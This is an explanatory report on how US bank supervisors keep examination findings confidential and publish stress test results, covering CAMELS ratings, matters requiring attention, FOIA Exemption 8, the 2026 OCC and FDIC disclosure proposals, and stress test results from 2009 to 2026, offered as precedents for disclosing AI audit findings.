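# Confidential bank examinations and published stress tests as precedents for disclosing AI audit findings

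## What bank supervisors learn and who may see it

Bank supervisors are public agencies that inspect banks. Their staff may read a bank's internal records, question its managers and order it to change. US supervisors keep most of what they learn about any one bank secret, and the law generally forbids the bank to reveal it too. But in 2009 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began to publish stress test results, which show how named large banks would fare in a severe recession. Both practices are precedents for deciding who should see the findings of an AI audit, which is an assessment of a frontier AI developer's models, safeguards or safety practices by someone outside the team responsible for them.

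### Why the state inspects banks

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and lends most of the money out for years. It cannot call in a thirty-year mortgage just because a depositor wants cash. This works as long as only a few depositors want their money at the same time. A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw at once because each fears that the bank will run out of money.

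Suppose a bank holds $10 billion in cash, $40 billion in mortgages and $50 billion in business loans. It owes depositors $92 billion, and the remaining $8 billion belongs to its shareholders. Depositors ask for $30 billion within a week, so the bank pays out its cash and must sell loans to raise the other $20 billion. If buyers offer only 70 cents on the dollar because the sale is hurried, the bank must sell about $28.6 billion of loans and loses about $8.6 billion on them. That loss exceeds the shareholders' $8 billion, so the bank becomes insolvent even though no borrower missed a payment. Any depositor who can foresee this has a reason to withdraw early, even one who thinks the loans are good.

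The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees US deposits up to $250,000 per depositor and bank. Because its insurance fund bears the losses on insured deposits, most depositors have little reason to ask how their bank lends, and examiners ask instead. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) describes the routine examination as a way to protect taxpayers from the liabilities that deposit insurance can create.

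Depositors with balances above the insurance limit can still run. In March 2023 customers withdrew large uninsured sums from several banks with assets of $100 billion or more, including Silicon Valley Bank, and the banks failed. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a final rule on supervisory findings, attributes the withdrawals to material weaknesses in the banks' finances. The episode suggests that publishing a bad finding is riskier for a bank than for most companies, because the news can prompt withdrawals that cause the bank to fail.

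### Which agency examines which bank

Which federal agency examines a bank depends on who chartered it and, for state-chartered banks, on whether the bank has chosen to join the Federal Reserve System. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, examines national banks, federal savings associations and the federally licensed branches of foreign banks, which totaled 986 institutions in July 2026. The Federal Reserve examines the state banks that have joined, about 700 at the end of 2025. The FDIC examines the insured state banks that have not, which make up most of the 2,700 institutions it supervised in March 2026. State banking agencies also examine the banks they charter, and they lead the examinations of eligible banks in alternate years.

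The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks, so a large group usually answers to more than one agency. At JPMorgan Chase, the OCC examines the national bank and the Federal Reserve examines its parent. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo to Federal Reserve supervisory staff, Guynn and Williams (2026) tell examiners to rely on the other agency's work where reasonably possible, on the condition that they have timely access to its supervisory information. Staff in several government offices may therefore read a "confidential" finding.

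### An examination from start to finish

The law requires a full examination of each bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The FDIC estimates between 1,319 and 1,978 examinations a year for its small banks alone. Supervisors keep offices at the largest banks all year and carry out several examinations there on separate subjects.

Examiners begin each cycle by asking the bank for documents such as loan records, financial projections, board minutes and internal audit reports. They compare these with the quarterly figures they have been monitoring from their own offices. On site, they read a sample of loan files to judge whether borrowers can repay and whether the bank has set aside enough for losses. They also test controls and interview managers. Much of the evidence comes from the bank itself, so the result depends on the bank's willingness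 to volunteer unfavorable information. It also depends on the examiner's willingness to write frank criticism.

Examiners then condense their judgment into a CAMELS rating, named for its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The system dates from 1979 and gained its sixth component, market risk, in 1996, according to the FFIEC (2026), the council through which the agencies coordinate their examination standards. The overall score is a judgment and need not equal the average of the six. The agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management component had the most influence on the overall score, particularly in recent years.

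A bank rated 3 or worse gets closer scrutiny, according to the Philadelphia Fed (2014), and supervisors may require a bank rated 4 or 5 to tighten its lending controls or raise new capital. Only the bank's top management learns the rating.

Banks had complained that management counted for too much. In May 2026 the council proposed to end the "special consideration" that examiners give it, and to reserve management ratings of 3 or worse largely for weaknesses that create material financial risk, unreliable reporting or significant breaches of law. The proposal would also have dropped a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the factors examiners weigh when rating management. On December 4, 2026, FFIEC (2026) announced a final version that keeps the basic structure. It does not bind examiners immediately, and OCC examiners will use the existing system until the OCC adopts the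 changes through its own procedures (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026).

Examiners finish by holding an exit meeting with the bank and then sending a written report to its management and board. Guynn and Williams write that the criticisms in the report should not differ materially from those made in the meeting. The most important criticisms are issued as matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are confidential written findings of weaknesses that the bank must correct. The Federal Reserve also issues matters requiring immediate attention, which are more urgent.

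What qualifies as an MRA changed in 2026. The OCC and FDIC rule took effect on November 2, as the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) notes. It permits an MRA on either of two grounds:

- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and the departure has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.
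- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law.

For findings that fall short of a matter requiring attention (MRA), an examiner may offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore and need not show to its board. The Federal Reserve's own test for findings about safety and soundness, in the memo by Guynn and Williams, is whether a weakness has caused significant harm to the bank's financial condition or has a significant probability of causing it. If a bank finds a weakness that meets this test and promptly starts to repair it, supervisors will presumptively record an observation instead of issuing an MRA, which gives banks a reason to speak up first.

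Opponents of the OCC and FDIC rule argued that it would stop examiners from acting early, since poor policies and procedures often come before financial trouble. The agencies replied that their supervisory experience did not support this, and that the new standard could have covered the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. Throughout 2022, they said, a considerable rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable, so a bank's exposure to one could have been grounds for an MRA. The wording permits examiners to act on such risks, but they may not do so. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of problems, though it thinks this unlikely. It expects to issue fewer MRAs and to save banks more than $100 million a year.

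After receiving the report, the bank sends supervisors a plan for correcting each finding, carries it out and submits evidence. Supervisors check the evidence, then either close the finding or ask for more work. A bank that needs more time applies for an extension with new dates and interim milestones.

Supervisors can be slow to close findings. *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026), an evaluation by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, traced 15 findings at 13 large and foreign banking organizations. Six came from reviews that compared several banks at once, and supervisors took several months to close five of those six after receiving the bank's evidence. The inspector general's staff picked the cases by judgment, so the share is weak evidence about findings in general, but Federal Reserve staff told them that such delays were common. Supervisors have since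 changed the procedure. If a bank's internal audit department is effective and has confirmed the fix, they review its work and generally do no testing of their own.

If the bank does not fix the problem, supervisors can lower its rating or take enforcement action. Informal actions are commitments that stay confidential, while formal actions are legally enforceable and mostly public. Under the 2026 rule, failure to correct a matter requiring attention (MRA) is not in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for a formal order. To establish one, the agency must find an imprudent practice that has caused material harm or is likely to, which is a higher standard than for an MRA. A serious finding can therefore stay open for a long time without the public knowing.

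### The capital ratio and the stress test

Much of what supervisors do publish concerns one number, the CET1 ratio. This is a bank's highest-quality capital (common equity tier 1, chiefly ordinary shares and retained profits) divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. If cash counts at zero, mortgages at half their value and business loans in full, the bank in the example above had risk-weighted assets of 0 + 20 + 50 = $70 billion before the run. Its $8 billion of capital gave it a CET1 ratio of 8/70, or 11.4 percent. If it then had to write off $3 billion of business loans and earned nothing in the meantime, its capital would fall to $5 billion, its risk-weighted assets to $67 billion and its ratio to 7.5 percent.

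A stress test does this calculation for a hypothetical recession, using models that project a bank's losses, income and capital from assumed changes in conditions such as unemployment and house prices. The main result is the bank's lowest projected CET1 ratio during the recession, which helps determine how much extra capital large US banks must hold.

Prescott and Slivinski, writing just after the first stress test results came out in 2009, distinguish stress tests from routine examinations by their purpose. The government wanted the 2009 test to restore the confidence of investors and creditors, so the results had to be public. A routine examination serves the supervisor and the insurance fund, and its results can stay confidential.

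### What is public and what is confidential

The legal term for the protected material is confidential supervisory information. According to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*, the FDIC's definition covers examination reports, ratings, non-public enforcement actions and even a bank's internal documents about supervisory matters.

Supervisors do release totals. The Federal Reserve publishes its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2025) twice a year, and its *Supervisory Developments* reports that the eight US banking groups that regulators class as globally systemically important had 121 open findings at the end of 2025, an average of about 15 each. Smaller groups, with less than $10 billion in assets, had 1,007 among more than 3,300 institutions. These totals do not show how the 121 findings are divided among the eight groups. In February 2026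 the Federal Reserve began reviewing its outstanding safety-and-soundness findings and closing or downgrading those that did not meet its new standard, so a lower count in later reports may reflect the new standard as much as safer banks.

The table shows the usual treatment of each kind of information, including resolution plans, in which large banks explain how they could fail in an orderly way.

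| Information | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly financial reports | Anyone | Some weeks after the quarter ends |
| CAMELS ratings | The bank's leadership and its supervisors | After an examination, generally every 12 to 18 months |
| Examination reports and MRAs | The bank's management and board, and its supervisors | After each examination |
| Informal enforcement actions | The bank and its supervisors | When the bank makes the commitment |
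| Formal enforcement orders | Anyone, in most cases | After the agency issues the order |
| Stress test results | Anyone, bank by bank | After each test, usually in June |
| Stress test models | Federal Reserve staff in full; the public through the documentation that the Federal Reserve releases | Documentation comes out from time to time |
| Resolution plan, public part | Anyone | After the bank files the plan |
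| Resolution plan, confidential part | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC | When the bank files the plan |
| Aggregate supervisory statistics | Anyone, without the names of banks | Twice a year from the Federal Reserve |

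## The rules that keep examination findings confidential

The agency that examines a bank can refuse public requests for the examination report under exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, and it can resist demands for the report in lawsuits under a privilege that judges developed. The agencies' own rules forbid the bank to share its copy.

### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

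The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, requires federal agencies to give their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 8 covers information contained in or related to the examination, operating and condition reports that agencies use to supervise financial institutions. The words "related to" extend the exemption to supervisory letters and internal memos.

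The leading case is *Consumers Union v. Heimann*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1978. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, wanted the Comptroller's records on whether banks were obeying the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders state the cost of credit. The court held that Exemption 8 covered the records and found two purposes in the exemption's history. The main one was to protect the security of banks, because an examiner's frank evaluation could start an undue run if it became public. The other was to protect the relationship between banks and their supervisors, since banks might cooperate less fully if competitors and the public could read the results.

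The first purpose hardly applies to the records in that case, because depositors are unlikely to empty their accounts over a misstated interest rate on a loan form. The case for keeping such findings secret depends almost entirely on the argument about cooperation, which is a claim about how banks behave and could be false.

Exemption 8 permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. In proposing new disclosure rules, the OCC (2026) says it will withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if the law prohibits release. Examination findings are therefore secret largely because of the agencies' own policy, and the agencies could relax much of that secrecy without asking Congress. Regulators chose to do this when they released the 2009 stress test results.

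### Demands in a lawsuit

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters exchanged within or between agencies if a private party could not obtain them in litigation with the government. What it covers therefore depends on which privileges the courts recognize, and one of these is the bank examination privilege.

The same appeals court explained that privilege in 1992, in *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency*. Shareholders suing a bank holding company for securities fraud wanted its supervisors' records. The court described supervision as an informal and more or less continuous exchange, in which examiners comment and the bank responds. It reasoned that both sides would be less candid if outsiders could obtain what they wrote to each other.

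The bank examination privilege is narrower than Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act. It protects supervisors' opinions and recommendations, and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material. For example, a litigant who needs an examiner's statement that a developer is 90 days late on a $40 million loan can usually get it, but the privilege covers the examiner's opinion that management is too optimistic about being repaid. One paragraph often contains both facts and opinions, so a judge may have to read the records privately and separate them.

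A judge can also order the release of opinions if the need for them is great enough. The 1992 decision lists the considerations: the relevance of the evidence, whether the litigant could get it elsewhere, the seriousness of the case, the government's role in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid. The requester's need is not a factor under Exemption 8, so a shareholder with a serious fraud claim may obtain records that a journalist cannot, although the OCC can make its consent conditional on a court order that keeps them from the public.

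The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it. A bank that receives a subpoena for examination records must notify the OCC immediately, so that the agency can intervene, and must tell the court about the OCC's rules.

### The bank's own copy

Each agency's confidentiality rules are in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in part 4 for the OCC, part 261 for the Federal Reserve and part 309 for the FDIC. Under the OCC's current rule, an examination report remains the OCC's property even in the bank's files. The bank may show the report to its own directors, officers and employees and, where business requires, to its attorneys, its auditors and in some cases a consultant. The bank needs the OCC's approval before showing it to almost anyone else.

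The FDIC's current rule is stricter. According to its *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank needs approval for nearly every disclosure outside its own staff, though it may pass certain examination materials to its parent company without approval. The Federal Reserve Board defines confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information that Exemption 8 covers, and includes anything "derived from or related to" information it creates or obtains through supervision, so a bank's paraphrase of that information is also confidential.

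The OCC's rule also refers to the federal statute on theft of government property, which carries fines and prison terms. An executive who published an examination report on his own bank could apparently be prosecuted for stealing from the OCC. The OCC now thinks this reference has deterred banks from making lawful disclosures, and even from asking for permission. It received 102 requests concerning supervisory information in 2025, about one for every ten institutions it supervises. That number is consistent with the OCC's view, but it would also be low if few banks wanted to share.

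### What a listed bank may tell its investors

The confidentiality rules can conflict with the duties of a bank with publicly traded shares. Securities law requires the bank to report regularly on its finances and known risks, and forbids statements that mislead investors about anything material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A fall in the bank's CAMELS rating from 2 to 4 would very likely be material, but the confidentiality rules forbid the bank to disclose it.

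Banks meet their duties to inform investors and to keep examination findings confidential by reporting the facts without mentioning the supervisor. Suppose examiners tell a bank that it has set aside $1 billion too little for losses on office building loans. If the bank accepts this, its next quarterly report must show the $1 billion charge, and it can describe the condition of the loans in as much detail as it likes. It may not say that examiners prompted the change. If the bank disputes the finding and leaves its reserves unchanged, investors see no charge and do not learn of the disagreement.

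This arrangement roughly follows the line between fact and opinion that the court drew in 1992. It works less well when the material fact is an act of the supervisor. The OCC gives the example of a consent order, a formal enforcement order that the bank agrees to. The order becomes public once both sides have signed it. Until then it is confidential, and the bank may not release it even if the terms are settled. A bank that praises its risk controls during that time could mislead investors, so the cautious course is to say little about them.

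The OCC acknowledges an "inherent tension" between its confidentiality rules and the securities laws. It has not proposed a solution, but it asks whether banks should be allowed to include some supervisory information in their regular reports to investors and, if so, which categories. Those reports are public, so allowing this would give outsiders far more information than most of the agencies' proposals would.

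### The 2026 proposals

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board approved a proposal to rewrite part 309, and the OCC issued its proposal for part 4 on August 3. Both would let banks share supervisory information with listed kinds of recipients without asking permission first. Banks had told the agencies that the existing rules made it hard to fix problems examiners found, work with outside firms and investigate merger partners. The FDIC says it already routinely approves many requests to share this information.

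The OCC would divide its nonpublic information into two classes. CSI would be whatever Exemption 8 or the bank examination privilege covers. The rest, such as confidential details of the OCC's own finances, would carry restrictions only where the OCC imposed them. The FDIC keeps a single broad category, "confidential information", which includes any FDIC record exempt from FOIA and anything derived from it.

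Both agencies would exclude from confidential supervisory information (CSI) the documents that a bank produces for its own business and keeps in its own files. A business plan on the bank's computers would belong to the bank, while the copy it sent to the OCC would be CSI. Simpson Thacher, a law firm, doubts in its memo *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) that this settles harder cases, such as an internal document that discusses a compliance problem. But the OCC's wording does not count supervisory feedback, or any summary of it, as the bank's own records, so a board paper that sets out the examiners' criticisms would stay confidential.

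| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Allowed, with no confidentiality agreement | Allowed, with no confidentiality agreement |
| Outside lawyers, accountants and auditors | Allowed with a confidentiality agreement | Allowed on the same terms as other service providers |
| Service providers | Allowed with a confidentiality agreement; includes financial technology firms that serve the bank's customers | US-incorporated firms only, with a confidentiality agreement and a log of what the bank shares |
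| Candidates for senior executive posts | After a job offer, with a confidentiality agreement | While under consideration, one at a time for each post, with a confidentiality agreement and the board's approval |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three other banks in five years; no limit once the parties have signed a merger agreement | Up to three for each transaction, during good-faith negotiations |
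| A shareholder with more than half the votes | Allowed with a confidentiality agreement | Not included, but under consideration |
| Nonprofits that combine data from several banks | Not included; the FDIC asks for comments | Allowed with a confidentiality agreement |

The agencies also set different tests for using these permissions. An FDIC-supervised bank could share when necessary or appropriate for business purposes, while under the OCC's text sharing must be necessary or appropriate "for the efficacy of the supervision process". The OCC's test sounds narrower, but the agency plainly believes that merger talks can meet it. It argues that a buyer who knows a bank's weaknesses is better able to fix them.

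Sharing supervisory information privately in a merger might affect the examination itself. If a buyer could make its offer depend on the seller's next rating, the seller would have a strong reason to press examiners for a good one, and examiners would know that a poor rating could stop the deal. The OCC would therefore forbid the parties to mention supervisory information in any agreement between them. The buyer must also acknowledge in writing that examiners did not produce the information for its benefit, and waive any claim against the OCC if the information proves wrong.

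Wider sharing could weaken the privilege in court, since a litigant may argue that the agency cannot protect a document that the bank has shown to a dozen outsiders. The OCC asserts in its text that sharing waives nothing, because the OCC, the bank and the recipients have a "common interest" in effective supervision. That common interest is plausible for a firm the bank has hired to fix a weakness that examiners found, but less so for a trade association, which may want the information to argue against the OCC's practices. Judges decide how far the privilege extends, and they may not accept the OCC's account.

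The OCC would also drop the reference to criminal penalties. It cites recent court decisions that cast doubt on whether the theft statute applies, the administration's policy against criminal penalties for regulatory offenses, and the Justice Department's sole authority to prosecute. The OCC could still refer cases to the department but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), the FDIC's proposal contains no similar change.

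### What the public would see

Under the OCC's proposal, a bank could share confidential supervisory information privately with an affiliate, a contractor or a merger partner, in most cases under an agreement that the OCC itself could enforce in court. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (2026) misleadingly reported that banks could "publicly share" this information. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bulletin to bank chief executives, describes the agency's aim as permitting disclosure "in limited circumstances". Depositors and ordinary shareholders would learn nothing new about a named bank's current rating or its open matters requiring attention (MRAs).

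Outsiders would gain more from the provisions on old records and on combined data. The OCC would release records at least 25 years old when someone requests them under FOIA, unless an exemption applies and there is also good cause to keep them secret, such as personal details in the file. It reasons that by then most of the people involved have left and most of the criticisms no longer apply, so release would neither discourage candor nor help competitors. The FDIC's version would allow a bank to disclose information after 25 years, unless the FDIC told it not to, but would not require it to, so a bank with an embarrassing history could keep that history secret.

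Twenty-five years is a long wait for anyone who wants to hold a supervisor to account. OCC records from 2007, just before the financial crisis, would not become available until 2032. The OCC asks whether a different period would strike a better balance, and whether it should itself publish ratings and MRAs once they reach a certain age, perhaps without the banks' names.

Combined data could appear much sooner. Under the OCC's proposal, a bank could give its findings to a nonprofit, which would remove the names, combine the findings with those of other banks and publish the result. The OCC gives the example of a university studying the risks of new technologies. Each data collection could last at most three months, and the bank and the nonprofit would have to describe it beforehand in a written agreement. A trade association could use the material to argue for its members' interests instead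 of publishing it.

Readers would need to treat such data with care, because banks would choose whether to take part and an association campaigning against MRAs would have good reason to collect the ones that look petty. Removing names may do little to hide a bank's identity when only a few banks share its size or line of business. The FDIC has proposed no rule on this, but it asks how to stop readers from identifying the bank behind a finding and what to do about inaccurate published summaries.

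Both agencies would also keep a general power to disclose more. The OCC could release nonpublic information whenever it judged this necessary or appropriate. The FDIC would require "good cause" and lists eight factors to consider, including the recipient's intended use, whether another source is available and the risk to financial stability. The agency already applies this standard internally and would now write it into the rule.

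### Reactions and status

The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) moved its comment deadline from August 31 to October 5, 2026, when the OCC's comment period also ended. Both rules were still proposals at that point.

Bankers had asked for much of this. ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, said it had advocated the FDIC's change. CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, said in its comment letter that the proposal addresses barriers to sharing information for common and legitimate business purposes. Morrison Foerster welcomed both proposals but would prefer one set of definitions for all the agencies.

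The sharpest objection is to the OCC's proposed terms for service providers. A law firm or consultant that receives supervisory information would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. Banks can already show examination findings to their lawyers without this condition, so the proposal would tighten the rules in this respect. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) adds that easier sharing would require greater vigilance.

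In early August, Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the Federal Reserve had no comparable proposal. Later that month, Simpson Thacher thought the Federal Reserve might follow. The Federal Reserve Board's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2019) had proposed an earlier update of part 261. The FDIC notes that the other federal regulators already allow some disclosures without prior approval. Until the agencies align their rules, a banking group with more than one supervisor has to check whose information a document contains before sharing it, because the OCC's permission does not cover the Federal Reserve's findings.

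## What stress test publication has included since 2009

On May 7, 2009, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC published estimates of how much 19 named banking groups could lose in a deep recession, and how much new capital each would need to get through it. The Federal Reserve has since changed how much it publishes and what happens to a bank that does badly on the test.

### The 2009 program

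Supervisors called the exercise the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). By late 2008, investors knew that large banks would lose heavily on mortgages, but not which banks would lose most. Barr (2025) recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that the banks could not give convincing answers themselves, so investors assumed the worst. Barr worked at the Treasury at the time and later became a Federal Reserve governor.

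The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes the method. Each bank estimated its losses and revenue for 2009 and 2010 under two economic scenarios, one matching the consensus forecast and one considerably worse. Supervisors supplied typical loss rates as a guide, such as 21 to 28 percent on subprime mortgages in the worse scenario, and checked the banks' answers against their own estimates. They then calculated how much capital each bank would need immediately to end 2010 with adequate capital ratios. The stricter of their two requirements was a ratio of at least 4 percent for "Tier 1 common" capital, a forerunner of CET1.

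In the worse case, the 19 groups would lose about $600 billion. Their loan losses would total 9.1 percent over two years, a higher rate than US commercial banks had in the worst years of the 1930s. Nine groups needed no new capital, and the other ten were short by the amounts below, in billions of dollars.

| Bank | Shortfall on end-2008 figures | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 |
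| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 185.0 | 74.6 |

The final column reflects the banks' first-quarter results and the steps they had taken since December. These adjustments greatly changed the figure for Citigroup, which had announced an offer to exchange preferred shares for common ones. A reader who saw only the final figures would have thought Citigroup was in better shape than GMAC, a car and mortgage lender. Because supervisors published both columns, readers could see how much of Citigroup's improvement came after the end of 2008.

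Officials had disagreed about naming the banks. Some feared that publishing a bank's shortfall would start a run on it. But a single total for all 19 would have left investors guessing which banks were weak, the problem the program was supposed to solve. Supervisors published the names to restore confidence. They had released a paper on their method two weeks before the results, so analysts could judge the test before they knew which banks had done badly.

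The government had also promised money. A bank with a shortfall had 30 days to write a plan for raising capital and until early November to carry it out. If private investors would not provide enough, it could apply to the Treasury, which offered to buy preferred shares that would convert into common shares if needed. The Treasury already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 groups.

By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of Tier 1 common capital, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009). Nine of them raised the capital privately, and only GMAC needed more government money. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, but judging how much of the recovery was due to the results requires the price studies.

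The episode, often cited as proof that publishing bad news about banks can be safe, is good evidence that it can be when the government has promised to cover any capital shortfall the news reveals. It is much weaker evidence about publication alone, because investors learned of the results, the Treasury's offer and the FDIC's guarantees of bank debt within a few months of one another. Barr, who defends the program, says that the government backstop "played a big role" in its success.

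### Annual tests and public objections

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year and to publish a summary of the results. The act did not specify how detailed the summary had to be.

The Federal Reserve published less about its next exercise, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR) of early 2011, than it had about SCAP. It used CCAR to decide whether banks could pay more to their shareholders. It described its approach but did not publish any bank's projected losses or capital, so investors learned how a particular bank had fared only if the bank told them. Several banks announced higher dividends that March, while Bank of America disclosed that the Federal Reserve had objected to its planned increase.

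In March 2012 the Federal Reserve resumed publishing results for each bank. Four of the 19 groups, including Citigroup, fell below at least one required ratio. The Federal Reserve has published bank-level results every year since.

A bank could fail CCAR on quantitative or qualitative grounds. It failed the quantitative part if its capital would fall below the minimum in the recession scenario while it paid shareholders as planned. It failed the qualitative part if the Federal Reserve was dissatisfied with how well it assessed its own risks and capital needs. In either case, the Federal Reserve could object to the bank's capital plan and restrict its payments to shareholders, and it announced its objections publicly.

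In 2014, the Federal Reserve objected to the capital plans of Citigroup and three other banks on qualitative grounds. Citigroup had enough capital in the projected recession, but the Federal Reserve criticized its ability to estimate revenue and losses in parts of its global business. Examiners make a similar judgment confidentially when they rate a bank's management.

Banks complained that the qualitative assessment was subjective, and the Federal Reserve gradually gave up its power to object, starting with smaller and simpler firms. Barr explains that a 2020 rule made the assessment part of ordinary supervision. Examiners still judge how well large banks plan their capital, but they now put their criticisms in confidential reports, so the public knows less about this than it did in 2014.

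### The stress capital buffer

The 2020 rule also linked test results directly to capital requirements. Until then, large banks all had to hold a buffer of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets above the minimum, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020). The rule replaced this with a stress capital buffer calculated separately for each bank. The first of these buffers ranged from 2.5 to 7.8 percent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Issues Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2020).

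The formula is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023):

Stress capital buffer = the greater of 2.5 percent and (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

The dividends are those the bank plans to pay on its common shares in the fourth through seventh quarters of the projection. Before 2020 the Federal Reserve assumed that a bank would make all its planned dividends and share repurchases for nine quarters, so the change favored banks that return a lot of money to shareholders.

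Goldman Sachs's results illustrate the calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Bank-Specific Results* shows that the bank's CET1 ratio fell 2.7 percentage points in the 2025 test, from 15.0 percent to a low of 12.3 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the bank's buffer as 3.4 percent. The planned dividends must therefore account for the remaining 0.7 points or so, about $4.8 billion on risk-weighted assets of roughly $690 billion.

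Two other numbers complete Goldman's requirement. Every bank must have a CET1 ratio of at least 4.5 percent, and the largest and most interconnected banks carry a surcharge, which in Goldman's case is 3.5 percent:

4.5 + 3.4 + 3.5 = 11.4 percent

A bank that drops below its total capital requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share repurchases and bonuses. A published stress test result can therefore cost a bank's shareholders money even if no investor reads it.

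The test results are more informative than the buffer, because the buffer cannot go below 2.5 percent. Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon both have a 2.5 percent buffer, but in the 2025 test Bank of America's ratio fell from 11.9 to 10.2 percent, while Bank of New York Mellon's lowest projected ratio was 11.6 percent, above its starting ratio of 11.2 percent.

Banks can also challenge their buffers. Morgan Stanley did so in July 2025, after receiving a preliminary buffer of 5.1 percent, and made 14 arguments about the models. The Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration* (2025) rejects 12 and accepts two. One of the accepted arguments concerned losses in a miscellaneous category that includes private equity. The other concerned the share of its money that a bank recovers when its largest trading partner defaults, which the Federal Reserve had set at 10 percent for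 every bank. The Federal Reserve conceded that these models had not worked correctly for Morgan Stanley and cut the bank's buffer to 4.3 percent.

So the June 2025 results had overstated Morgan Stanley's risk, and investors had relied on them for three months. The appeal corrected a mistake that might have remained if the bank had had less reason to contest it. Appeals are a one-sided way of finding errors, though, since no bank will appeal because its losses look too small.

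### The June 2026 results

The latest test covered 32 banks. In the hypothetical recession, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 30 percent and commercial property prices fell by 39 percent. The banks lost nearly $708 billion, including about $203 billion on credit cards and $158 billion on business loans. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent before recovering to 12.7 percent. Every bank stayed above the 4.5 percent minimum.

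The drop of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in any of the six previous annual tests, where it ranged from 1.8 to 2.8. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributes much of the change to higher interest income, partly because rates fell less in this year's hypothetical recession than in last year's. The set of banks was also different, since the 2025 test had only 22. For these reasons, the smaller drop does not show that banks became safer by the same margin.

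The Federal Reserve ran its 2026 stress test on largely unchanged models and published the results as usual, but the results did not change any bank's capital requirement. In December 2024, bank trade associations had sued the Federal Reserve, complaining among other things that the public had never had a chance to comment on the models it used to set requirements. The Federal Reserve then agreed to seek comments on them. In February 2026, while still reviewing the comments, it voted to keep the existing capital buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with revised models.

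The freeze has left some buffers far from the levels the latest results would imply. The table gives CET1 ratios and buffers in percent. The formula would add planned dividends to each fall in the CET1 ratio.

| Bank | Start of 2026 test | Lowest point | Fall (percentage points) | Buffer in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | 22.6 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| First Citizens | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
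| Capital One | 14.3 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | 14.3 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 14.6 | 12.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Wells Fargo | 10.6 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

First Citizens, which bought much of the failed Silicon Valley Bank, is the most striking case. It has the lowest permitted buffer because it had never had one based on a stress test, and its total requirement is 7.0 percent. If it held only that much, the projected fall of 4.5 points would leave it at 2.5 percent, far below the legal minimum. It actually holds 11.2 percent, so the danger is not immediate. Anyone can do this calculation because the Federal Reserve published the figures.

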